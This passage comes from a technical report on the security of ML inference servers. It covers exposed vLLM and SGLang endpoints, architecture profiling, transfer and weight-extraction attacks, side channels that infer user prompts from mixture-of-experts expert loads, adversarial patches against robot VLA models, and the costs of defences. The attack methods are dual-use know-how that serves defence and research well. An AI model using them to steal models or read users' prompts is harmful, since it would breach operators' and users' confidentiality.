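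The defaults also weaken the developers' case. PyTorch opens a coordination service that, by default, listens on all of a machine's network interfaces. According to vLLM, this happens even in single-machine deployments, where no other computer needs the service. An operator who doesn't read the documentation therefore runs a system that is more exposed than it was designed to be.

SGLang's default is safer because its web server accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, according to the project's list of launch options. This protects a developer who is trying out a model. But a company that serves other machines directly has to change the setting, which makes every unprotected endpoint on that server reachable.

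MITRE classes the weight-transfer flaw as missing authentication for a critical function, which puts the fault in the software, as the critics do. A maintainer could instead call it a configuration error, because the server was vulnerable only if the operator had set no keys. MITRE's description seems better. Few operators who leave out a key intend to let strangers copy the weights, and a server can easily refuse requests to copy them until a key is set.

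SGLang's current treatment of administrative functions shows that requiring authentication by default is practical. The main drawback is that existing programs stop working until someone gives them a key. SGLang-Omni has so far left its administrative endpoints unauthenticated by default, which its *RL Admin Control* says is "for backward compatibility".

Even on a well-isolated network, an attacker may be able to make a server send requests to internal services. Many servers download images or audio from addresses that users supply, and the vLLM project warns that a malicious user could supply the address of an internal service, so the request would come from inside the network. SGLang's CVE-2026-15974 is a flaw of this type. vLLM's optional tool for running model-written code creates a similar risk, because by default its container may be able to reach the host's network.

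### Putting a proxy in front of the server

vLLM's main recommendation is a reverse proxy, a separate server that receives all requests from outside and forwards only those the operator allows. The proxy can also check identities, limit how often a client sends requests and keep a log. An application that needs only chat completions would then expose one path, and every profiling and control endpoint would be out of reach.

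The proxy should use a list of permitted paths rather than forbidden ones, so that a new endpoint stays hidden until the operator permits it. An operator who had blocked only the three control functions on vLLM's older page would now be exposing at least the six that appear only on the newer one. Plugins can also add endpoints that vLLM's key doesn't protect, and a list of permitted paths hides those too.

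A proxy protects only the traffic that passes through it, so a firewall has to block clients from connecting directly to the server's port. vLLM can also open a second port for gRPC, and this port has no authentication or encryption. Callers there can pause the engine, put it to sleep or, in some configurations, shut it down. vLLM keeps this port closed by default and recommends using it only between services on a private network.

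If clients send predictions to TensorFlow Serving through gRPC, a proxy rule that allows the whole port may also allow profiling. The proxy therefore has to check which function each call invokes and forward only prediction calls. Operators can still collect traces of the live service from inside the private network.

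## What an attacker gains from the architecture

The best evidence that an architecture is worth stealing comes from adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause wrong answers). An attacker normally needs a network's weights to work out which small changes to an image will fool it. Without the weights, an attacker can try a transfer attack, which means training a substitute network, finding changes that fool the substitute and hoping they also fool the original.

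### Fooling the original with a substitute

Hu and colleagues tested whether the architecture that DeepSniffer recovered made transfer attacks more successful. The victim was ResNet-18, and an attack counted as a success only if the victim assigned the image to a particular wrong class chosen in advance. The researchers took 100 images from each of ten classes and altered each image to fool four substitute networks at once, because a change that fools several networks is more likely to fool another.

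| Architecture of the substitutes | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|
| Mixture of SqueezeNet, Inception, AlexNet and DenseNet | 14.6 |
| VGG family | 18.1 |
| DenseNet family | 25.5 |
| ResNet family, without ResNet-18 | 43 |
| Recovered by DeepSniffer | 75.9 |

A substitute from the right family scored 17.5 percentage points higher than the best unrelated substitute, and using the recovered architecture added another 32.9 points. Closed-set identification could therefore help an attacker even when it picks the wrong architecture, because it often still gets the family right.

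The comparison may overstate the benefit of a profile. ResNet-18 is a well-known public design, but none of the comparison groups included it, so the experiment doesn't cover an attacker who guesses it. The ResNet substitutes were all deeper, with 34 to 152 layers, which may also have affected the result. The test also had only one victim model.

Later research gives less weight to the substitute's architecture. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the commercial image-recognition services of Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google, using 180 combinations of substitute, training data and attack algorithm. None of the three architectures they tried (Inception, VGG and ResNet) was consistently the best substitute. Transfer attacks did poorly on average, but every kind tested had a success rate significantly above zero. The study shows what an attacker can do without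 knowing the target's architecture, but it could not measure how much a matching substitute would have helped, because the companies had not disclosed their architectures.

How an attacker trains the substitute matters too. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that substitutes trained on adversarial examples produce stronger transfer attacks than ordinarily trained ones do, both within and across architectures. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found little difference when other convolutional networks replaced ResNet-50 in a varied set of substitutes. An attacker with several good substitutes may therefore lose little by not knowing the victim's design. But that experiment measured success against many targets, so it didn't test whether matching the architecture helps against a particular one.

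*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that a permissive test can overestimate how well attacks transfer. Hu and colleagues' test was fairly strict in one respect, because it required a specific wrong answer. Their result is good evidence that a close match can help a great deal, but the gain may differ for other victims.

An attacker who can query the victim freely has less need for the architecture. Mao and colleagues note that query-based attacks are more powerful than transfer attacks but take more resources and are easier to notice. The architecture is most useful to an attacker who can study one device at length but wants to fool others without sending them many suspicious inputs.

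### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can also copy a model by sending it inputs and training a substitute on its answers. Zhao and colleagues define the substitute's fidelity as how closely it matches the target. They cite research that achieved performance similar to GPT-3.5's with few resources, which suggests that useful copying doesn't require the original's exact design. Duddu and colleagues' results support this. The substitutes they built from an inferred depth were nearly as accurate as the originals, even though one was much larger than the model it copied.

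These results don't isolate the effect of the architecture. A fair test would train two substitutes on the same answers, one with the victim's architecture and one with a different architecture, and compare their fidelity. Hu and colleagues compared matching and non-matching substitutes, but they measured only how well adversarial examples transferred.

The architecture matters more to an attacker who wants the exact weights. In a network with ReLU activations, the output follows a straight line until some neuron switches on or off, where the line bends. For example, a network with one neuron might compute:

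f(x) = 2 × max(0, 3x − 6)

Suppose a network with one neuron outputs zero up to x = 2, after which its output rises by 6 for each unit of x. An attacker who finds the bend learns that the neuron switches on at 2 and that its input and output weights multiply to 6. Weights of 1 and 6 would give the same function, so the attacker doesn't need to know which pair the owner used. In a larger network, the attacker has to find the bends for every neuron and work through the layers in order, which is easier if they know how many neurons each layer has.

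*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) presents a way to extract a network's weights without knowing its architecture. The attacker guesses a layer's size, tries to extract its weights and checks for signs that appear only when the guess is wrong. With a profile, the attacker would not need to guess. But the method requires the network's raw numerical output, and the services that Mao and colleagues attacked return only labels with confidence scores.

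Exact extraction has also worked only on very small networks so far. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) describes tests on a digit-recognition network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The best earlier attack couldn't recover any layer beyond the third. The new one recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in each deeper layer, assuming the attacker had already extracted the preceding layers perfectly. The whole network has 14,352 weights, not counting biases. ResNet-18 has about 800 times as many, so knowing its architecture wouldn't make its exact weights easy to extract.

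### What a competitor would learn

Trade-secret law generally protects information that is valuable because it isn't widely known, provided its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company's changes to a published architecture might meet that test, even though the architecture itself doesn't. For example, Oygenblik and colleagues examined a drone model whose developer had modified YOLOv5. A competitor could read about YOLOv5 in public documents, but not about the modifications.

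A profile could also help a competitor estimate the company's costs. Suppose a trace shows 40 standard transformer blocks with a width d of 4,096. At 12d² weights per block, they contain about 8.05 billion weights. Each token needs about two operations per weight, or about 16 billion operations. At the speed Hugging Face measured on an A100, one GPU could process at most about 15,000 tokens per second. Anyone who knows that GPU's rental price can then estimate the minimum cost of serving the model.

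The trace may also show which kernels the company fused, what numerical precision it chose and how it divided the work between processors. A paper about a similar model might leave out these details, although they affect how much the model costs to run. But a competitor wouldn't learn from the trace which other designs the company had tried, or how it had chosen and cleaned its training data.

### How much the secret is worth

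The main objection to valuing an architecture highly is that the weights cost far more to produce. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so training the model in the example on a trillion tokens would take about 4.8 × 10²² operations, or more than six years on one A100 at the same speed. A competitor who copied the design would still have to pay for this computation and find suitable data.

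The competitor would save only the cost of searching for the design. If the company had tested 20 designs, each with 1% of the computation of the full training run, the saving would be 20% of the cost of that run. The saving would be much larger relative to the final run for a small network whose developer had trained hundreds of candidates in full, and close to zero for a developer who had adopted a published design.

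Many developers fine-tune a published model, so the architecture is not much of a secret. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) say in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* that developers make most vision-language-action models this way. These models control robots by turning camera images and written instructions into movements.

Identifying the public base model behind a victim model can be more useful to an attacker than reconstructing a custom architecture, because the base model's weights are also public. Fine-tuning changes those weights but often leaves much of what the model learned intact, so the attacker has a model closely related to the victim model without training a substitute.

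Pang and colleagues tested this by designing image patches to disrupt a public base model, then placing them in the camera view of robot models derived from it. They needed no access to the robot models to design the patches. The patches covered 5% of the image and substantially reduced the robots' success at their tasks. The effect was strongest when the researchers had used the correct base model, and it nearly disappeared for some robot models, including those whose fine-tuning had greatly changed how they represented images.

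Part of the damage came from the patch blocking the robot's view. Without a patch, the robot model OpenVLA completed 68.8% of simulated tasks on average. A plain grey patch reduced this to 48.2%, so only a drop below that would show a benefit from knowing the base model. The developers of these robot models had also publicly named the base models, and a profile would help an attacker only if the developer had kept the base model secret.

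### Inferring what users send to the model

Knowing which model a server runs can also help an attacker learn what its users write, if the model uses the content or shape of the input to decide which computations to run. In most networks, the same kernels process arrays of the same shapes whatever the input contains, so a profile reveals a prompt's length but not its subject. For example, a 50-token prompt about a cold takes about as long as one about cancer.

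Mixture-of-experts models do this for every token. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, studied DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an open language model with 26 such layers of 64 experts each. In every layer, a part called the router selects six experts for each token. The load on an expert is the number of prompt tokens that the router sends to it:

Lᵢ = Σₜ Sᵢₜ

Here Sᵢₜ is 1 if expert i processes token t and 0 otherwise. A 50-token prompt produces 300 selections per layer, an average load of about 4.7 per expert. The loads vary with the prompt's subject because different experts tend to process different kinds of text. When Ding and colleagues compared prompts about the common cold with prompts about haemophilia, the loads on 353 of the 1,664 experts differed significantly. For liver cancer and colon cancer, which are more alike, the number was 85.

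The model runs its experts one after another, and each expert launches one kernel for its activation function. That kernel uses more GPU threads when the expert has more tokens to process. Ding and colleagues counted the threads with NVIDIA's Nsight tools, and the resulting values had a correlation of 0.993 with the true loads. They then trained a classifier to infer which of 116 illnesses a synthetic health prompt mentioned, a task where random guessing would be right 0.9% of the time.

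| Model | Experts per layer | Short free text (%) | Long free text (%) | Short template (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 56.5 | 68.8 | 99.9 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 | 74.4 | 94.5 | 100 |
| TinyMixtral | 4 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 47.3 |

The researchers recorded the loads behind the table's figures inside the model's own software. When they measured loads through GPU counters instead, accuracy on DeepSeek-V2-Lite was 99.8%, but they report this only for short templates. A template makes the task much easier because the surrounding words stay the same, so most variation in the loads comes from the few details that change. The lower accuracy on free text better indicates what an attacker could learn from ordinary conversations.

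The model's responses can leak even more because the model generates them one token at a time, so an attacker may be able to identify the exact six experts each token used. There are about 75 million ways to choose six experts from 64, and the router makes a new choice in every layer. Ding and colleagues reconstructed 82.5% of the response tokens on a GPU, although they timed memory accesses rather than reading performance counters.

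To prepare the attack, Ding and colleagues had to run the same model on known prompts. This took about an hour for 10,000 prompts, so identifying the model is the harder step if its owner keeps its name secret. They say Nsight doesn't require administrator rights, but this depends on the driver's settings. The attack on prompts also needs a separate kernel for each expert, so it would not work on a server that fused the experts' work.

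Batching would be another obstacle. The counters can separate different programs on the same GPU, but if one server program processes several users' prompts together, each expert's load is the total for all of them. SGLang's built-in record of expert use has the same limitation, but it would directly disclose a prompt's expert loads if the server handled only that prompt during the recording.

### Inferring what an image contains

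*Shape and Substance* (Hadad and Guri, 2026) reports a similar leak from vision-language models, which answer questions about images, running on a user's own computer. The tests used CPU timings and cache counters instead of GPU counters. Some of these models divide an image into a grid of m by n tiles and add a small version of the whole image, so they process mn + 1 tiles. A portrait image in a 1-by-2 grid produces three tiles, and a square one in a 2-by-2 grid produces five.

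On an Intel processor, LLaVA-NeXT took about 48 seconds to process a portrait image and 110 seconds to process a square one. Any program on the computer could detect such a large difference by watching how long the processor stayed busy. An older version of the model, which resizes every image to the same square, took nearly the same time whatever the image's shape.

Timing couldn't distinguish images of the same shape, but the number of cache misses sometimes could. Square images of random noise caused about 16.9 billion misses, while synthetic X-rays caused 17.9 billion. Hadad and Guri combined time and cache misses to sort images into four classes: medical reports and chest X-rays, both in portrait format, and encrypted data and technical drawings, both square. The classifier was right 84% of the time. Shape alone would have given about 50%, because it narrows the choice to two classes.

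The evidence for recognising content is much weaker than for recognising shape. The researchers generated the images themselves and gave each class a fixed shape, whereas real documents and X-rays vary more. On an AMD processor with a larger cache, the time difference remained but the difference in cache misses disappeared. The attack also assumes a malicious program running under the victim's user account. On an ordinary Linux desktop, such a program can often open the user's image files directly, so the side channel matters mainly when the system restricts the program's access to files but not to timings or counters.

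## Defences and what they cost

A defence against profiling attacks can remove detail from the profiler's record, make its timings less precise, weaken the link between timing and model structure, or withhold the record altogether. Anwar and colleagues suggest countering InferNet with dummy work, random scheduling, less precise profilers, and restricted, audited access, but they tested none of these. Other researchers have measured some of them, mostly against different attacks.

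### Removing names, shapes and counters

The best evidence on what a record reveals without kernel names or shapes comes from a strong attack that Li, He and colleagues (2021) built to test their defence tool, *NeurObfuscator*. They generated 12,000 random image networks, half for 32 × 32-pixel images and half for 224 × 224, and profiled them on two NVIDIA GPUs. They then trained predictors similar to DeepSniffer's using only the measurements in the table.

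| Measurements for each kernel | Layer error rate, small images | Layer error rate, large images | Channel error, small images | Channel error, large images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.08–0.13 | 0.18–0.30 | 0.46–0.47 | 0.16 |
| Duration and memory traffic | 0.02–0.10 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Duration, memory traffic and cache counters | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The layer error rate is the one Hu and colleagues used for DeepSniffer. The channel error adds the relative errors in a convolution's input and output channels, so a channel error of 0.16 could mean an 8% error in each.

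Deleting names and shapes protects very little if the observer can still read the counters. Removing the counters as well does more, but the predictors still recovered most of the layer sequence from durations alone. The test networks came from the same generator as the training networks, so a real victim's architecture might be harder to predict.

Engineers need not lose anything when names are removed. ExecuTorch already keeps the graph and the timings in separate files, and a developer who has both can combine them. Someone who finds only the timing file has roughly the information in the first row of the table.

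### Limiting the rate and precision of readings

*Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2019) reports tests of two limits, first published in 2018. The spy read the amount of free GPU memory, which any program could request, and used it to work out which of 50 websites a person was visiting. The tests didn't involve performance counters or neural networks. The researchers retrained the spy's classifier with each limit in place, as a real attacker would.

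Limiting readings to two a second, instead of thousands, still left the classifier's precision at around 40%. Rounding the memory figure to steps of 8,192 KB reduced precision to about 7%. Combining steps of 4,096 KB with a rate limit reduced it to almost 4%, close to the 2% expected from guessing.

Naghibijouybari and colleagues expect similar limits to work for performance counters, but they didn't repeat their neural-network attack under them. The result may not carry over, because a web page loads once and changes quickly, whereas an architecture stays the same for months, so an attacker limited to slow readings can wait. The rounding step also has to be large enough for the value it hides. A language model with 7 billion two-byte weights takes up 14 GB, and rounding that to the nearest 8 MB changes it by less than 0.1%. The reading would still reveal the model's approximate size, unless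 the server reserves a fixed share of memory whatever model it runs.

### How many runs it takes to average out noise

In the earlier timing example, suppose an observer knows that a layer takes 1,024 inputs and wants to know whether it has 4,096 or 4,608 outputs. At 1 TB per second, the two versions take 8.39 and 9.44 microseconds, a difference of 1.05 microseconds. Adding random jitter with a standard deviation of 5 microseconds to the reported times hides this difference in any single run.

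The observer averages n runs and chooses the wider layer if the average is above the midpoint between the two times. If the jitter is independent from run to run, the average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. For a 5% chance of error in each direction, the midpoint has to be 1.645 standard deviations from each true time:

δ/2 = 1.645σ/√n

n = (3.29σ/δ)² ≈ 250

The calculation assumes that the observer has measured both versions on identical hardware, so any constant overhead cancels out.

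Now suppose the profiler rounds every start and end time down to a multiple of 100 microseconds. Most runs begin and end within the same step, so the profile shows a duration of zero. If the layer happens to start just before the next step, the profile shows 100. With random start times, this occurs in 8.39% of runs for the narrower layer and 9.44% for the wider one. The average reading is still correct, but individual readings now have standard deviations of 27.7 and 29.2 microseconds:

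n = (1.645 × (27.7 + 29.2)/1.05)² ≈ 8,000

The original jitter doesn't increase this number as long as every true duration is between 0 and 100 microseconds, because how often a reading of 100 appears depends only on the average duration.

If the profiler instead measures each duration exactly and then rounds it to the nearest 100 microseconds, both layers always show zero, and no number of runs can separate them. This works only if the rounding step is much larger than the jitter. With a step of 10 microseconds, the jitter pushes readings from one step to the next, and the average again reveals the difference.

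| What the profiler reports | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Exact durations | 250 |
| Durations rounded to 10 microseconds | 330 |
| Start and end times rounded to 100 microseconds | 8,000 |
| Durations rounded to 100 microseconds | No number is enough |

Even 8,000 runs may not take long. A language model with 24 identical blocks runs 24 copies of the layer for every token, so an observer who can recognise those copies would have enough readings after about 330 tokens.

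Rounding also does little to protect totals. If one measurement covers 1,000 runs of the layer, the two versions take 8.39 and 9.44 milliseconds, and they can still be told apart after rounding to 100 microseconds. A profiler that publishes totals would have to round each duration before adding it up, but the total for every short kernel would then be zero, which is useless to an engineer.

For InferNet, rounding would also leave the names of the kernels that ran and the number of calls exposed. Anwar and colleagues suggest truncating the call counts too, but their classifier has a separate feature for whether each kernel appears, which no amount of rounding would remove.

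### Adding noise to the execution

A defender who can't change the profiler can make the model's execution less regular. Duddu and colleagues propose adding dummy computations and layers, but warn that the slowdown matters in real-time applications. They also propose corrupting the attacker's training data with false timings. It is hard to see how a defender would do that, since in their experiments the attacker collects the timings on the attacker's own machine.

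Random delays add a lot of running time. A delay drawn uniformly from 0 to 17.3 microseconds has a standard deviation of 5 microseconds and adds 8.7 microseconds on average, so the 8.39-microsecond layer takes about twice as long. Forcing an observer to average 8,000 runs would require delays of up to 99 microseconds, and the layer would then take almost seven times as long.

Looking for unusually short runs works better against such delays than averaging. Delays can only add time, so a run shorter than 9.44 microseconds must come from the narrower layer. With delays of up to 17.3 microseconds and no other jitter, about 6% of the narrower layer's runs are that short, so an observer would have a 95% chance of seeing one within 50 runs. With the 99-microsecond delays, the same chance would take about 280 runs.

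Dummy kernels are more promising against an aggregate profile because they change the call counts as well as the times. Anwar and colleagues recommend varying them from run to run, since an attacker could otherwise subtract them. Random scheduling seems less useful against InferNet, which doesn't use the order of kernels. It also can't reorder the layers of a network that is a simple chain, because each layer has to wait for the one before it. Pauses between kernels would lengthen the total running time but not the kernels' own durations.

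Researchers disagree about how well noise works against a trained predictor. Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues (2023) write in *DNN-Alias* that DeepSniffer is just as successful with 30% noise. But in Hu and colleagues' own test of DeepSniffer, 30% noise doubled the error rate, though most of the sequence remained readable.

### How browsers round GPU timestamps

WebGPU, the interface web pages use to access the GPU, is an example of reduced timing precision. A page can request a timestamp at the start and end of a pass, which is a group of GPU commands. Under the WebGPU specification, browsers round these timestamps as they round the ordinary clock available to web pages, normally to 100 microseconds. Chrome has a developer setting that turns off the rounding, because engineers who tune GPU code need finer times.

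The browser rounds each timestamp before the duration is calculated, so WebGPU is like the 8,000-run case in the table, where the difference can still be detected. A page can also run the same kernel many times within one pass and divide the total time by the number of runs, which largely removes the effect of the rounding. But it can do this only with its own kernels. To learn about another program's model, it would have to measure how much that program slows it down, and rounding is a more serious obstacle to that measurement.

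### Disguising the network's structure

NeurObfuscator leaves the profiler alone and changes the network, so that even an accurate record describes a misleading structure. Each change preserves the network's output. For example, a convolution with 64 output channels can become two convolutions with 32 each, whose results the network joins together. The tool can also insert a decoy layer U whose weights are all zero and add its result to the array X:

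X + U∗X = X

The decoy does not change the model's output but appears in the trace as another convolution. Li and colleagues measured the overhead of such changes on single convolutions.

| Change | Extra operators in the trace | Added time for that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent fusion | ReLU and batch normalisation | 14–15% |
| Split the output channels in two | Convolution and concatenation | 21–27% |
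| Split the output channels in four | Three convolutions and a concatenation | 38–49% |
| Insert a layer that copies its input | Convolution with 1-by-1 filters | 39–89% |
| Add a layer with zero weights | Convolution | 70–130% |

Other changes disguise the size of a layer. The tool can duplicate some channels, pad the filters with zeros, or alter how a kernel divides its work into tiles. These changes have to be deliberate because compiling alone produces too little variety. Li and colleagues tuned one convolution with AutoTVM three times, using 200, 400 and 800 trials, and got the same result each time.

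A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates, chooses the changes for each network within a time budget set by the user. With a 2% budget, the predicted layer sequence for ResNet-18 was 44 edits from the true 18-layer sequence, an error rate of 2.44 edits per layer. In a separate test on one convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels, the predictors estimated 207 input and 93 output channels. The changes to that layer added 2% to its running time.

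The effect seems surprisingly large for a 2% budget. If ResNet-18's 18 layers all took equally long, the budget would allow only about five extra operators, even at the lowest rate in the table. The layers take different amounts of time, though, and the algorithm presumably changes ones that take little. Still, many of the 44 errors probably come from predictors misreading patterns they had never seen rather than from decoys in the trace.

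Li and colleagues published their tool's source code, so an attacker could train on disguised networks to remove errors of that kind. Their paper includes no test of this. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, a later attack called NeuroUnlock learns how the obfuscation works and reverses it to recover the original architecture.

Ahmadi and colleagues responded with DNN-Alias, a tool that uses similar changes for a different purpose, which is to make all of a network's layers look alike by reducing the spread of their running times and memory traffic. Against DNN-Alias, the ordinary attack had an average error rate of 2, and NeuroUnlock had 1.1. DNN-Alias slows the network much more than NeurObfuscator does, to about 1.4 times the original running time.

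They count an error rate above 1 as secure. An empty list would score exactly 1, because every layer would be missing, so both attacks did worse than giving no answer. But an attacker who recovered all 18 layers of ResNet-18 along with 18 decoys would also score 1, and would have a design that works as well as the original, only more slowly. Whether the stolen version is useful matters more than the error rate. Li and colleagues left that question to future work, while Ahmadi and colleagues report that adversarial attacks on their disguised networks failed.

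NeurObfuscator appears to have no direct successor from 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *ObfusBFA* (2025), which disguises models to protect them from attackers who flip individual bits in memory. The developer regularly releases the program with a new pattern of changes, so an attacker who has learned one pattern has to start again. *ObfusBFA* treats side channels as out of scope, but this idea would suit defences against them.

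Hardware can also hide which memory addresses a program uses by encrypting and shuffling its reads and writes. Ahmadi and colleagues put the resulting running time at about ten times normal. Hiding the addresses would weaken DeepSniffer's method for finding connections between layers, which doesn't rely on a profiler.

### Taking the record away

Zhao and colleagues describe access control as a simple first line of defence that adds little computational overhead, and note that disguising an architecture may add more. UC Riverside (2018) reported that NVIDIA similarly planned to restrict access to its counters instead of making them less precise. Driver permissions and authentication on a server's endpoints both block outsiders from the profile while keeping it complete for trusted engineers.

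Anwar and colleagues also recommend auditing the use of profilers and limiting how often anyone can start one. The audit would leave evidence of an attack, but the limit would do little against InferNet, which needs only one profile of the victim.

NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, introduced with the H100 GPU, protects a virtual machine's data from the owner of the server, partly by encrypting what passes between the virtual machine and the GPU. NVIDIA disables the GPU's performance counters in this mode so that nobody can use them as a side channel. A separate developer mode turns the counters back on but removes the security protections. An operator therefore can't use the counters to investigate a fault that occurs only when the protections are on.

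Disabling the counters leaves other profiling interfaces available. PyTorch can still log the operators it runs on the CPU, and a client can still time the server's answers. Encryption doesn't hide when data moves or how much moves.

Other signals can cross the boundary between users even when the counters are off. *Veiled Pathways* describes channels between two isolated parts of one server GPU in NVIDIA's MIG mode, including one that uses changes in memory speed. That one is a covert channel, in which two programs cooperate to pass messages, so it doesn't show that a spy could recover an unwilling neighbour's network. *Energon* (2025) deals with identifying transformers from a GPU's power draw and temperature, which NVIDIA's ordinary status tool reports.

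When a model runs on a customer's own device, the attacker can remove any restriction on profiling, so the developer's main remaining option is to disguise the network. However, the attacker can probably study the disguise for as long as they like.

### What defenders lose

Rounding hinders engineers as much as attackers, because both look for small differences in time. Suppose an update makes the 8.39-microsecond layer 5% slower. With 5 microseconds of jitter, an engineer needs about 1,500 runs to detect the change at the same error rates as before. If the profiler rounds start and end times to 100 microseconds, the engineer needs about 48,000. An operator can collect that many runs on a busy server, but not when trying to explain a single slow request.

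Counters can also help protect a model. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses them to detect tampering with GPU programs. The operator records the counters while a trusted copy of the program runs. A checker later compares each kernel's counters with this reference and raises an alarm if they differ too much. The researchers tested four kinds of attack, including one that corrupts data by disturbing neighbouring memory cells, on two NVIDIA GPUs. At best, under controlled conditions, the system caught every attack with no false alarms.

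An operator who turns off a server's counters can no longer run this kind of check. Almusaddar and colleagues acknowledge that operators often disable software access to counters because the counters leak information.

ShadowScope could make the leak worse. It runs a small marker kernel before and after each kernel it checks, so that it can line up a recording with its reference. The markers show up clearly in the counters and can also encode details such as the size of the input. In a recording of AlexNet, they divide the trace into layers. An attacker who could read the same counters would not have to find the layer boundaries, which was one of the harder steps in the attacks on memory traffic.

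A proposed hardware version would avoid much of this conflict by checking the signals on the chip, without involving the driver or the CPU. Almusaddar and colleagues estimate that it would slow programs by 4.6% on average. The operator could then keep the counters closed to other software, but only on GPUs built with the new circuits.
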